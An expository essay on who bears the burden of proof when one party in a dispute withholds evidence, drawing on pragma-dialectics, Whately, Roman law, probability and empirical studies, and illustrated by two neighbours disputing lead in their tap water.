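# When one side of a dispute will not give its evidence: who bears the burden of proof, and how to proceed in good faith

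## The dispute and the terms needed to describe it

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim with reasons or evidence when somebody challenges it. Many disputes stall when one person makes a claim, another asks for the evidence, and the first declines to give it. Argumentation theory, epistemology, probability theory, the law of evidence and the economics of disclosure address what the two then owe each other, how much can be inferred from the refusal, and how they can still reach an outcome.

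Suppose Ana tells her neighbour Ben that the tap water in their building is over the legal limit for lead, and that she has seen a laboratory report. Ben asks to see the report, and Ana refuses. Ben will not take her word for it, so the conversation goes no further. Assume for now that both of them are sincere.

### Claims, doubt and denial

A claim is a statement that a person puts forward as true and that others may ask her to defend. Ana has made two claims: that the water is over the limit, and that she has seen a report to that effect. Ben can question them separately. He might accept that a report exists but question whether the laboratory tested the right tap, or he might question whether there is a report at all. *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2001) treats a challenged reason as a further claim, which the person who gave it must also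 defend. Neither side has to defend a statement that both accept as a starting point, such as that lead is poisonous.

On their account, the burden lasts until the speaker has defended or withdrawn the claim. They regard it as a procedural division of labour that gets claims tested, and attach no moral or epistemological merit to bearing it.

Ben can doubt Ana's claim or deny it. If he says, "I don't know whether it is; show me," he doubts it, which means only that he withholds acceptance. If he says, "The water is fine," he denies it, and so makes the opposite claim himself. When Ben only doubts, the dispute is non-mixed. Ana alone has a burden of proof, and Ben can ask awkward questions without taking one on. When he denies, the dispute is mixed, and each of them has a claim to defend. *Argumentation and resolving differences of opinion*, a chapter on talk between doctors and patients,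 applies the same distinction in the clinic, where one party's view may meet with doubt or opposition.

The difference is easy to miss in conversation, partly because a denial can be short. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) gives an example in which one speaker finds a broken vase and says to the other, "You dropped it!" The other answers, "I did not!", and the first replies, "Make me believe you didn't." The denial is a claim too, so both speakers now have to defend what they said.

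People also misdescribe the kind of dispute they are in, sometimes to their own advantage. If Ben has only asked for the report and Ana answers, "Then prove that the water is safe", she has treated his doubt as a denial and given him a burden of proof he never took on. Ben can also do the opposite, insisting that the water is fine and then, when Ana asks how he knows, protesting that he was only asking questions. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser class both moves as fallacies. As an honest precaution, they add, a doubter can say at the outset that he holds no view and only wants to hear the other side's reasons.

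A related mistake is to conclude "it is false" from "she has not supported it". Richard Whately, a logician and Anglican archbishop, described it in Whately (1836), *Elements of Rhetoric*. He wrote that an argument someone has satisfactorily answered should "merely go for nothing", yet people tend to suppose that its conclusion has been refuted too, as if no other argument could support it. In his account, they reason that if this argument is good, the assertion is true, and that because the argument is bad, the assertion is false. A weak advocate can therefore damage a sound cause. If Ana's report turned out to concern another building, Ben would have no more reason to say that the water is safe than he had before she mentioned it.

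### Having evidence and showing it

If Ana has read a competent report on the right taps, she has good evidence. Ben has only her word that the report exists. She can therefore be justified in believing something that he is not yet justified in believing, even if neither has reasoned badly.

Whately noticed that some people have good grounds for their judgments but cannot show them. People with long experience in a field but little practice in discussion are often very good judges, yet cannot give satisfactory reasons for their judgments. Everyone is in this position when judging character. We form an opinion of an acquaintance from looks, tones of voice, gestures and choice of words, but these sound frivolous when given as reasons because language cannot describe them adequately. Whately quoted with approval the remark that a physician who never acts without a reason he can state must be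 a mediocre one. He thought the inability to give reasons was a defect that education ought to reduce, but he allowed that in some subjects nobody could convey to a beginner everything that guides a practised observer.

Ana's position seems less excusable than that of Whately's physician, because she could hand over the laboratory report but will not, whereas he cannot show what he has. The only point from Whately's cases that applies to hers is that a belief can be well founded even if its holder has shown nothing to anyone. That does not discharge her burden of proof. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that a speaker can meet a burden of proof only by putting forward argumentation that the other side can examine, and they list "I assure you that" among the phrases a speaker may use to try to escape it.

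### Good faith

In this report, arguing in good faith means saying what one believes, wanting the truth, and being willing to change one's mind. A person arguing in good faith may still prefer one result. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think it is consistent to try to resolve a difference of opinion and to try to resolve it in one's own favour. Most people who argue do both.

Good faith does not require Ana to hand over every document. She may have promised the person who gave her the report that she would keep it private. She can keep that promise and still act in good faith if she believes what she says about the water and is ready to change her mind if a second test comes back clean. She would be acting in bad faith if, for instance, she had invented the report or had decided to keep her opinion whatever any later test found. Ben would also be acting in bad faith if he asked for the report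 having already decided to dismiss it.

Similarly, Paul Grice's maxim of quality, a rule from the philosophy of language, requires speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under this maxim, speakers must have evidence but need not show it. The communication scholar Sally Jackson derived from such maxims a general presumption that what a speaker asserts is acceptable. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare a similar presumption of their own to the expectation that a motorist approaching a red light will stop. Jackson's presumption lapses if the listener has independent reason to doubt the assertion, if the listener has reason to doubt that the speaker is cooperating, or if the context suggests that the speaker expects the assertion to be hard to accept.

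A refusal to show evidence is relevant to the second of these conditions, because a cooperative speaker would normally produce a document if she had nothing to lose by it. But Ana may have something to lose. Until Ben knows whether she does, her refusal gives him a reason to ask why, but it is far from proof that she is insincere.

### The Roman maxim

The best-known rule about who must prove comes from Roman law: *Ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat*, proof lies on the one who asserts, not on the one who denies. It comes from the jurist Paulus and is preserved in *Digest XXII, 3, 2*, part of the collection of juristic writings compiled for the emperor Justinian in the sixth century. According to Hohmann (1999), in *Presumption in legal argumentation*, the rule rests on fairness, not on a view that plaintiffs are less believable than defendants. He points out that criminal courts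 convict more defendants than they acquit, so a defendant is more likely guilty than innocent, yet the accuser must still prove the charge. Fairness also explains the exceptions. The excerpt just before Paulus's requires a person whose clan membership is in question to prove it, whichever side of the case he is on, because he is better placed to do so. The maxim fits a dispute like Ana and Ben's well as long as Ben only doubts the claim. If he denies it, the maxim would excuse him from proving anything, whereas van Eemeren and Houtlosser would give him a burden of proof because they treat his denial as an assertion of his own. It is also disputed whether the notion of a burden of proof is Roman at all. *Requiem for the Burden of the Proof* attributes it to the Roman-canonical procedure of the Middle Ages and finds it alien to the procedures of Rome itself, which would make the maxim much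 older than the doctrine lawyers have built on it.

### Whately's presumption

Whately instead asked what may stand without proof. A presumption in favour of something, as he defined it, means that it "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", whether or not it is probably true. Presuming a prisoner innocent, for example, means requiring his accusers to make their case first. Whately found a similar presumption in favour of existing institutions, because change is not a good in itself and whoever demands it should show cause. He found another against any opinion contrary to the prevailing one. He compared a person who forgets the advantage of a presumption to troops who leave a fortress they could have held and fight in the open field. Someone who answers an unsupported accusation by collecting proofs of his own innocence may look more suspicious than if he had told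 the accuser to prove the charge. One presumption can also rebut another. A person who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is itself an evil, so its defenders must show that it is necessary.

The weak point of Whately's account is that it is hard to tell what counts as established. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, reports the complaint that Whately gave no clear criteria for identifying a presumption, and the suspicion that Whately, an archbishop, was engaged in special pleading for his church when he presumed in favour of existing institutions. Alfred Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century writer on fallacies who developed Whately's view, conceded that a presumption in favour of existing beliefs might be no more than an appeal to popularity. *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed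 disputes* (2010) finds the account inadequate for everyday mixed disputes in which there is no status quo to presume.

Where people do think there is a status quo, each side tries to present its own view as that status quo. *Burden of Proof* (1998), a study of French television debates about astrology and parapsychology, describes how believers in telepathy present it as a fact that experiments established long ago, so that the sceptics seem to have to prove something. Similarly, Ben could say that people ordinarily assume piped water is within the limit, and Ana could answer that people ordinarily accept a neighbour's plain statement as true.

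### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

Burdens and presumptions determine who has to speak, but they do not measure how strongly anyone should believe a claim. That strength can be expressed as a credence or as odds. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 1/5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4.

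New evidence changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Take a box of five coins, four of them ordinary and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it without inspecting it, and gets heads. Before the toss, the odds that this was the two-headed coin were 1 to 4. A two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary one does so half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2. Then:

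odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before = 2 × 1/4 = 1/2

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a credence, which here is 1/3. The toss is evidence that the coin is two-headed, but the coin is still probably ordinary. Two more heads would each double the odds, raising them to 2 to 1, a credence of 2/3. A single tail would have a likelihood ratio of 0 and rule out the two-headed coin. An observation that is equally probable either way, such as the coin rolling under a chair, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

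The ratios multiply like this because, once one knows which coin it is, the result of one toss has no bearing on the next. Two people's accounts of the same toss would not count as two tosses. Two people can also agree about the ratio and still reach different odds if they started with different odds. Someone who initially believed that half the coins in the box were two-headed would go from even odds to 2 to 1 if the first toss landed heads.

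Doubt does not correspond to any particular credence. Ben might think Ana is 70 per cent likely to be right and still withhold acceptance, depending on what he would be accepting her claim for. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before one accepts a claim for a given purpose. Buying bottled water for a week requires weaker evidence than accusing the landlord of poisoning his tenants.

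### How the dispute can end

Ana and Ben resolve the dispute when they come to agree on the claim itself. Ana might show the report and answer Ben's questions about when and where the laboratory took the sample, so that he accepts that the water is over the limit. Or she might discover that the report is about another building and withdraw her claim. According to *Reasonable Non-Agreement in Critical Discussions* (2010), resolution in pragma-dialectics, the theory of argumentation to which van Eemeren and Houtlosser belong, means that either the doubt is reasonably overcome or the claim is retracted. A mixed dispute is harder to resolve, because if Ben had denied the claim and then gave up his denial, he might still doubt it, and Ana would still have to make her case.

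Scholars of the theory disagree about whether two people can follow all the rules of reasonable discussion and still fail to agree. The theory's founders, van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, wrote in 1984 that both sides may keep their positions without either being open to a charge of irrationality. Erik Krabbe examined the rules one by one and concluded that they do not allow this outcome. *Reasonable Non-Agreement in Critical Discussions* finds several passages that support the founders' view but no worked example that does.

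People who cannot resolve a dispute can still settle it, which means agreeing on a course of action while continuing to differ about the claim. Ana and Ben might fit a filter to the building's water supply and share the cost, Ana because she thinks the water is contaminated and Ben because he wants to stop arguing. They have agreed only about the filter, so Ana would be mistaking a settlement for a resolution if she later cited their agreement as proof that Ben now shares her view.

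Deciding a dispute means fixing its outcome by a rule or a judge. The tenants might vote on whether to replace the pipes, or the dispute might go to court, where the judge has to rule even if the evidence leaves them unsure. The law therefore distinguishes the burden of production, which is the duty to bring some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the judge remains unconvinced. The tenants don't have to agree about the water for the dispute to be decided, so Ben can lose the vote, pay his share of the new pipes, and still think the old ones were fine.

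## Working out who owes evidence

Under a rule of pragma-dialectics that applies directly to Ana's refusal, anyone who puts forward a claim must defend it if the other side asks. The rule belongs to the "opening stage" of a discussion, when two people decide to try to resolve their difference and divide the work between them. *The Opening Stage* (van Eemeren et al., 2009) describes a politician who broke it. In 1981 a former Dutch interior minister named Geertsma told a magazine he suspected that squatters and anti-nuclear protesters were paying for their protests with money from bank robberies. He said he couldn't prove it and that it was not his responsibility to find out, but the rule made him responsible for defending his claim.

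As long as Ben only doubts that the water is over the limit, Ana is in Geertsma's position. If she gave her word instead of a defence, Ben could only accept the claim or show openly that he does not trust her. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2002) make this point about personal guarantees in *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here*.

The 2009 chapter allows two exceptions. Ana need not defend her claim again if she has already defended it against Ben and neither what they both accept nor how they have agreed to argue has changed since. She also owes no defence to someone who will not commit himself to anything or follow any rules, because a discussion with him could not resolve the disagreement. Ana has shown Ben nothing, and he is willing to read the report, so neither exception applies. The two could also agree to divide the work differently. Ben might play devil's advocate and argue that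 the water is contaminated while Ana attacks the claim, which can be a good way to test it.

### When both have made a claim

If Ben says that the water is fine, the rule applies to him as well. People in a dispute easily overlook this because they tend to ask which of them has the burden of proof, as if only one could. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels call it a fallacy to treat the burden as falling on only one side, since the person who does so usually wants to avoid defending his own claim. When both sides have made a claim, they still have to decide who gives evidence first.

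Van Eemeren and Houtlosser work through a refusal to defend a claim in seven turns. They call the sequence a dialectical profile, a tool they take from Walton and Krabbe that specifies which moves each side may make. Suppose that Ben has said the water is fine. In turn 1 he challenges Ana to defend her claim, and in turn 2 she refuses. In turn 3 he asks why. Ana can reply in turn 4 by challenging him to defend his own claim. In turn 5 Ben can agree to go first or reject the challenge. If he rejects it, Ana may ask him in turn 6 why he will not defend his claim. In turn 7 Ben may not respond by challenging her to defend hers, because he already did so in turn 1, but he can propose that they discuss the order in which they will defend their claims.

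The restriction in turn 7 stops Ana and Ben from demanding evidence of each other forever. It also makes Ben, who issued the first challenge, responsible for opening the discussion about who should defend their position first. That discussion would have been premature before turn 4, because nobody had asked Ben to defend anything until Ana returned the challenge.

Ana can therefore legitimately refuse in turn 2, but only to postpone her defence. If she never gives one, she has broken the rule, whatever Ben does. If Ben has only expressed doubt, she cannot make the move in turn 4. The profile also follows only one of the answers she might give when he asks why. She could instead mention her promise to keep the report private, a reason unrelated to the order of defence.

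### Who goes first

Courts and parliaments have fixed procedures for deciding who speaks first, but neighbours have only rules of thumb. The person who raised the subject might start, or the one who proposes a new plan or attacks a generally accepted opinion. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also consider starting, out of fairness, with the claim that is easier to defend. They note that it can be hard to tell which claim that is, and that the rule works only if both sides accept it. Ana would go first under two of these rules, because she raised the subject and has a document she could hand over.

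Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's main answer draws on the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who distinguished having to defend a claim from having to defend it now. The burden of initiative is the obligation to defend a claim before the other side defends its own. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think it falls on whoever upsets the premises that the two people have so far shared, openly or tacitly, and that define their relationship. They call these premises the pragmatic status quo. This is narrower than Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions, because it depends only on the two people talking.

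They compare two dialogues. In one, a speaker mentions that Jan is leaving for Warsaw the next day at ten in the morning. The listener asks whether that is so, the speaker answers "Yes, isn't it?", and the listener says that as far as he knows the train departs every odd hour. Both now have a claim to defend. But the first speaker was only passing on information and had no reason to expect it to conflict with anything the listener believed, so he may wait until the listener has justified the objection. He then has to defend what he said about the time. In the other dialogue, about the broken vase, "You dropped it!" is an accusation, and the speaker can hardly suppose that the listener already accepts it. The accuser therefore has to go first, and he may not legitimately say "Make me believe you didn't".

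The idea that accusing differs from informing in this way comes from Fred Kauffeld, a scholar of rhetoric. In *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens*, Kauffeld (1997) warned against hastily applying legal notions of presumption to other kinds of argument, above all to deliberation about future action. He looked instead at what a speaker does in saying something. In a later paper, which van Eemeren and Houtlosser quote, he held that speakers are not obliged to prove many kinds of utterance on demand, but that someone who makes a proposal or an accusation "cannot responsibly dismiss an addressee's demand for proof". He gave a different reason for each case. People expect a proposer to have good reasons for her proposal, and she should share them if she wants it accepted. An accused person has a right to deny the accusation, and can do so properly only after the accuser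 has given reasons for it.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser extend this to everything people say. Someone who makes a proposal asks the listener to change what he expects of the relationship, and someone who makes an accusation asks him to change his view of what it has been so far. Promises rarely conflict with what the listener takes for granted, whereas requests easily can. Among assertions, informing and explaining usually fit with what the listener already accepts, while claiming and accusing do not.

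Whether proposals carry a burden of proof is less settled than Kauffeld's account suggests. Godden and Wells (2022) report in *Burdens of Proposing* that, according to most of the literature on deliberation, someone who merely suggests an option has no burden of proof, and only someone who recommends choosing it has to defend it. They argue instead that proposers do have burdens of proof for their proposals.

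Whether Ana has to give evidence first depends largely on how she brought the subject up. If she mentioned the lead in passing, as one neighbour warning another, and Ben replied that the water was fine, Ben would have to go first. If she began with "You won't believe this, but", she would have to go first, because she showed that she expected opposition. She would also have to go first if she said that the landlord was poisoning them, or that the tenants should stop paying rent until he replaced the pipes.

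It is somewhat odd that Ben has to go first in the friendly version, since Ana has a laboratory report. The rule about initiative and the rule about the easier defence give opposite answers, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser do not say which should prevail. Their answer also requires the two neighbours to agree on what they had been taking for granted. Ben may have assumed that they both trusted the water supply, and Ana that they both trusted each other. This uncertainty hardly matters for a clear accusation, since nobody thinks the accused had already accepted the charge, but it matters much more for an ordinary factual remark like Ana's. Ben can avoid this problem by doubting her claim without denying it.

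### Accused people who cannot prove their innocence

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels release one side from its burden of proof in one kind of mixed dispute. A man accuses his fiancée of cheating on him, and she denies it. Her denial is a claim, so by the general rule she should defend it. But it would be very hard for her to show that something never happened, and van Eemeren and his colleagues think it senseless to give a burden of proof to someone who has no access to the information needed to meet it. The couple should agree that for the time being only he has to prove anything. She still has both a right and an obligation to answer his arguments, so if he produces a hotel receipt with her name on it, she can't just reply that she has nothing to prove.

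The exception depends on what the accused person can show, so it does not cover every claim with a "not" in it. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, mentions the slogan that nobody can prove a negative and cites several scholars who have argued that people ordinarily can. Ben's claim that the water does not exceed the limit is negative, but a laboratory could test the tap, so he could not claim the fiancée's exemption. He might still reasonably ask to give his evidence second.

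### How seventy pupils judged refusals

A rule for resolving disputes is of little use if the people involved find it unreasonable. In 2002 van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels reported an experiment with 70 Dutch secondary-school pupils, aged 17 and 18, none of whom had studied argumentation theory. The pupils read 32 two-turn dialogues, each with a short description of who held which view, and rated the last turn of each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Where possible, the researchers left out who had raised the subject, so that the pupils would not simply assume that this person should start.

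In 16 of the dialogues the last speaker said that he had nothing to prove and that the other person should do the proving. These dialogues were of four kinds, with four examples of each:

| Kind of claim | Example | Who refused to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Anita says that Robert cheated on her | The accused |
| Proposal | Eric wants to raise a speed limit from 120 to 150 km/h | The defender of the existing limit |
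| Accepted opinion | John says that French is easier for Dutch pupils than English | The person who held the common view, that English is easier |
| Neutral | Two party members disagree about whether Adams is suitable for parliament | Either side, as neither view had a presumption in its favour |

The other 16 served as fillers. Ten of them contained no fallacy, and the rest contained fallacies from earlier studies, such as personal attacks.

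The pupils gave the reasonable dialogues an average of almost 5.7, and rated an accused person's refusal to prove his innocence as no less reasonable. They found the other refusals unreasonable, including those by people defending the status quo or a common opinion. But they were less severe when the person refusing had a presumption on his side than when the claim was neutral. In half of the group the last speaker also gave a reason for refusing, for example that the other person was the one proposing a new plan, but this made no significant difference to the ratings.

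Rudeness may explain some of the pupils' judgments in the 2002 study, but not all of them. A person who answers a request for reasons with "Why do I have to explain that?" is being rude as well as evasive, and van Eemeren et al. raise this worry about a companion experiment. In that experiment, 39 students judged 48 dialogues and found it about as unreasonable to shift the burden of proof onto someone who had only expressed doubt as to attack him personally. Its three fallacies averaged 2.97 for reasonableness, against 4.51 for sound moves. In the 2002 study, however, the accused speakers refused just as curtly and the pupils did not mind. The researchers had also worded the reasonable dialogues just as bluntly. A more serious limitation is that the pupils were judging other people's disputes, so we don't know whether they would have been as strict about their own refusals.

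### Whether one side can owe more than the other

So far each side has owed a defence of its own claim, with differences only in timing and in the special case of the accused. Many people believe that burdens can be more unequal than this, so that one side need not argue and wins unless the other proves its case. The philosopher William Lycan, for example, has written that anyone who calls something impossible, when it is not obviously so, owes an argument, whereas the view that it is possible stands by default.

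Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that an unequal burden of proof is rarely legitimate. As FutureLearn's *What is the Burden of Proof?* summarises their paper, whether it is acceptable depends on whether it serves the aim of the inquiry. In a formal debate, a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it, because the judges are assessing the teams' performance, not trying to find out the truth. Criminal courts do try to find out the truth, but they also protect people's rights, even when this sometimes gets in the way of the truth. For example, a New Zealand court dismissed a charge of marijuana possession against Chris Fowlie because the police had found the drug in an unreasonable search. When the aim is to find out what is true, Dare and Kingsbury think that both sides almost always have an equal burden, and that a person who waits for their opponents to fail is arguing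 from ignorance.

Their main example of what goes wrong otherwise is the history of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors accepted that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting research that linked them to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, but the medical profession summarily dismissed it. Their 1988 double-blind trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role. The US National Institutes of Health did not issue a consensus statement making antibiotics the default therapy until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think that doctors treated the acid theory as a default and placed too heavy a burden of proof on its rival.

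The delay looks like a failure, but an unequal burden may not have caused it. A doctor who at first thought the bacterial theory unlikely would have needed strong evidence to come to think it likely, even if she held both theories to the same standard. The objection would then be that the profession gave too little weight to the evidence it had, especially after the trial. Dare and Kingsbury need something like this distinction, because they do not expect scientists to drop their work whenever somebody claims that apricot pips cure cancer. They say the consensus view already has its evidence. They also allow a few real exceptions, such as tax law, where the taxpayer has the records.

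Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think the two camps are talking about different burdens. An attitudinal burden, in their terms, is a requirement to have enough evidence for one's view. A dialectical burden is a requirement to provide that evidence in a discussion or a process of reasoning. They compare this to the difference between needing a visa and having to show it. A foreigner in the United States needs one even on a frozen lake in New Jersey, but only has to show it at places like Newark airport.

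A person cannot discharge an attitudinal burden or pass it to somebody else. If Ana has read a sound report, she has the evidence she needs, but she still needs it, because she would be wrong to keep her belief if the report turned out to be worthless. She can, however, shift a dialectical burden to Ben by giving him the report. She has then done what the discussion required of her, at least until he finds something wrong with it.

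Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens. If two people only want to know whether a claim is true, whatever raises the probability of the claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount, so the standard for accepting one cannot be stricter than for accepting the other. It can be stricter when they also have a practical aim. Aijaz and colleagues adapt an example from Dare and Kingsbury in which a man has come to clean his brother's gutters and finds that his own ladder is too short. He should climb his brother's ladder only if he has good evidence that it is safe, but he can stay on the ground without evidence that the ladder is unsafe, because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutters dirty. If a fall would be 99 times as bad as clean gutters would be good, he should be more than 99 per cent sure that the ladder is safe before climbing.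 A driver who reaches a fork in the road, late for an appointment, needs no more evidence for turning left than for turning right, because either mistake would be equally bad.

Dialectical burdens are often uneven even when truth is the only aim, because people don't have time to examine everything. If a stranger says that his name is Chris, making him prove it would be a waste of time. Someone who says that the Crimean War was a fake should expect to make his case first, because refuting him would take endless work and he could dismiss any document as part of the hoax. Burdens can also become uneven as evidence is found. Once the driver at the fork has good evidence that the appointment is to the left, a passenger who still wants to turn right should explain why.

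This distinction explains how Lycan could be right. On the dialectical reading, he is saying only that, as the debate stands, those who think something possible can wait for a new argument from the other side. On the attitudinal reading, he would be saying that philosophers may believe something possible without any evidence, which Aijaz and colleagues call very controversial.

How heavy a speaker's dialectical burden is depends partly on whom the speaker is trying to convince. Aijaz and colleagues discuss the pianist Edward Steuermann, who was approached by a man after a concert. The man said he had written an essay demonstrating that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did so himself, and the man thought for a moment and told him he was lying. Onlookers who wanted to know whether anyone could play such music from memory could take Steuermann's word,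 since he was an authority on his own playing. To convince the man, Steuermann would owe more evidence, which he could easily provide by playing a piece from memory if there were a piano nearby.

Ana is likewise an authority on what she has read. Other neighbours might reasonably accept her word that there is a report, but her word will not be enough if she wants to reach agreement with Ben, who does not accept it. She could also decline to argue. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, whom Aijaz and colleagues discuss, compares a man who will not justify his own name at a party to someone who refuses a game of chess and so breaks none of its rules. Ana could also say that she is breaking no rules by not arguing, but then she could hardly complain that Ben was still unconvinced.

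### Presumptions

The word "presumption" covers both the ladder and the Crimean War, but Bodlović argues that the two kinds of case create different obligations. A cognitive presumption is a claim that is currently the most plausible candidate for the truth, such as that the Earth is a globe. A practical presumption is something people act on when they are uncertain, short of time and anxious to avoid the worse mistake. In his example, Mark and Alice have been invited to a party and would like to go unless John is there, because they dislike him so much that he would ruin their evening. They don't know whether he is coming and their train is about to leave, so they presume he will be there and stay at home. They do this even though his chance of coming is about a half.

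On the standard account, anyone who rejects a presumption of any kind must argue against it. Bodlović thinks this is too simple. If Steve, who belongs to the Flat Earth Society, rejects the globe, he also rejects nearly everything Diane could use to persuade him. He could give an argument she would accept, but it would also help if he merely explained his position, for example by saying that the government fabricated the evidence. Diane won't believe it, but she will know what to attack. Bodlović therefore holds that Steve owes either an argument or an explanation. But if Alice wants to go to the party after all, she ought to give an argument that Mark can accept. Explaining that, according to the tea leaves, John won't come would not persuade Mark, who doesn't believe in tea leaves, and would use up time they could have spent telephoning John.

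He also shows that people understand the Roman maxim "she who asserts must prove" in at least three ways. It may put the burden on the person who speaks first, says something controversial, or makes a positive claim. Ana spoke first and made a positive claim. Whether her claim was controversial depends on what people in the building already thought of their water, so an argument about the maxim could easily turn into another argument about the water.

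Neighbours with a baby might stop using the tap as soon as Ana mentions lead, without thinking that she is probably right. That would be a practical presumption, and Ana would be wrong to cite it as evidence for her claim. Lewiński (2017), in *Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions*, argues that theorists do not need the concept of presumption. He thinks its definitions vary so much because it explains nothing that other concepts do not already explain. For instance, he thinks that Grice's maxims or the principle of charity already account for the presumption that speakers are telling the truth.

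### Whether burdens belong in discussions about belief

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a more general objection in 2007. A court has to decide whether to convict, so it needs a level of proof above which it will do so. In many discussions people only become more or less confident of something, and nothing depends on their reaching a particular level of confidence. Suppose Ben starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the water is over the limit, and thinks Ana would be three times as likely to say what she said if it were true as if it were false. His odds rise to 3 to 4, a credence of about 43 per cent. Ana has given him some reason to believe her, and it is hard to see what it would add to say that she had or had not met her burden of proof. Aijaz and colleagues say they could agree with Hahn and Oaksford that such a burden has little point unless there is "a threshold degree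 of conviction above which an action should be adopted".

Hahn and Oaksford also think that argumentation theorists took the concept of burden of proof from law too hastily, and they trace the error back to Whately. In *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno (2010) reply with an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that it would be profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps his money and B gets what he wants. A therefore has the burden of proof, which Wigmore described as the risk of failing to persuade. B also takes some risk by keeping quiet, since he can't tell how weak an argument might persuade M. Wigmore thought that this was the situation wherever people try to persuade, at home and in the market as well as in court. The main difference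 he saw was that the law specifies in detail which propositions each side must establish.

Walton and Macagno then separate two levels of burden. A global burden concerns the whole dispute and consists of the participants, the thesis that one of them has to prove or cast doubt on, and the standard of proof that the thesis must meet by the end. A local burden applies to a single move in the argument. If A cites a town planner who expects prices to rise, and B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, A has to deal with the charge of bias, perhaps by answering that many other experts agree. Local burdens can pass back and forth like this while the global burden does not change.

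They concede that people in ordinary conversation seldom agree beforehand on an issue or a standard. They reply that we often have to infer the issue from context anyway, because otherwise we could not tell whether an argument was relevant.

Wigmore's example is a good answer to the charge that burdens of proof belong only in court, but a weaker answer to the point about belief. M has to decide what to do with his money, so he has a threshold, and Hahn and Oaksford could accept the whole example. Walton and Macagno themselves find no global burden in negotiations or at the start of a deliberation. Ana and Ben have a global burden if, say, the tenants won't pay for a filter until someone satisfies them that there is too much lead. If Ben just wants to know how worried he should be, Ana has no standard to reach, but it is still her turn to answer because he has asked about something she said.

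## Asking for the evidence and understanding a refusal

A user of an online forum once asked for a decisive reply to an argument that kept recurring. Person A says that X is true. The user sees no reason to believe it and asks for evidence, but A only repeats the claim. The user explains that A has the burden of proof and is breaking a rule of logic by not meeting it. A repeats the claim again and becomes abusive. The user then invokes Hitchens's razor, the journalist Christopher Hitchens's maxim that a claim made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence, and declares the claim refuted.

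The user had every right to ask for evidence, but made two mistakes. The first was to treat neglecting the burden of proof as an error in logic, since A could neglect it without breaking any logical rule. The second was to call X refuted. Hitchens's razor at most allows the user to set X aside, and a user who denies X has to defend that denial.

People who replied pointed out that neither side had shown any curiosity. "Please provide evidence" sounds like a question, but in that exchange it meant "justify yourself to me", and A may not have wanted to. They suggested asking "How do you know?" instead, which is easier to answer because people often have grounds they would not think of as evidence, such as something a friend told them. If Ben asks Ana how she came to see the report, she might say a plumber showed it to her and asked her not to pass it on. Ben still would not have the report,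 but he would know why, and that there is a plumber he could talk to.

Another suggestion was that whoever wants to change someone's mind should make the effort to persuade them, and whoever wants the truth should look for it. This is compatible with the rule of pragma-dialectics that Ana must defend her claim because she made it, whatever she wants. The rule concerns what she owes, while the suggestion concerns who has a reason to make an effort when the other person will not. If Ana wants Ben to help pay for a filter, she has a reason to persuade him. If Ben wants to know whether his children can drink the water, he will have to find out himself, even if he is right that Ana has the burden of proof.

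### What the doubter owes

Ben can make the request easier to meet by saying why he doubts the claim. *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) says that theorists have paid much more attention to what a claimant owes than to what a doubter owes. Its "burden of criticism" is what a critic owes if the other side asks about the criticism, not a duty to criticise.

In van Laar and Krabbe's example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure, and he asks why she doubts the investigations. Van Laar and Krabbe don't think Bruce is evading his burden of proof. He still has it, and Wilma's answer could show what she and Bruce need to sort out first. Ana can likewise ask Ben why he doubts her, but she will still owe him a defence once he replies.

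Van Laar and Krabbe rank challenges by how directive they are, meaning how much they tell the claimant about the kind of answer that would help. Ben could put his request at several levels:

| Kind of challenge | What Ben might say | What Ana learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pure challenge | "Why do you think it's over the limit?" | He wants an argument |
| Bound challenge | "Are you sure? What if the laboratory sampled a tap that nobody had run for weeks?" | She should find out how the laboratory took the sample, or show that it makes no difference |
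| Denial with an argument | "It isn't over the limit. The water company tested it in March and found almost no lead." | She has to deal with the company's test |
| Argued challenge to something they had both accepted | "We agreed to trust that laboratory, but it has since lost its accreditation." | She can no longer rely on that agreement, and she knows why |

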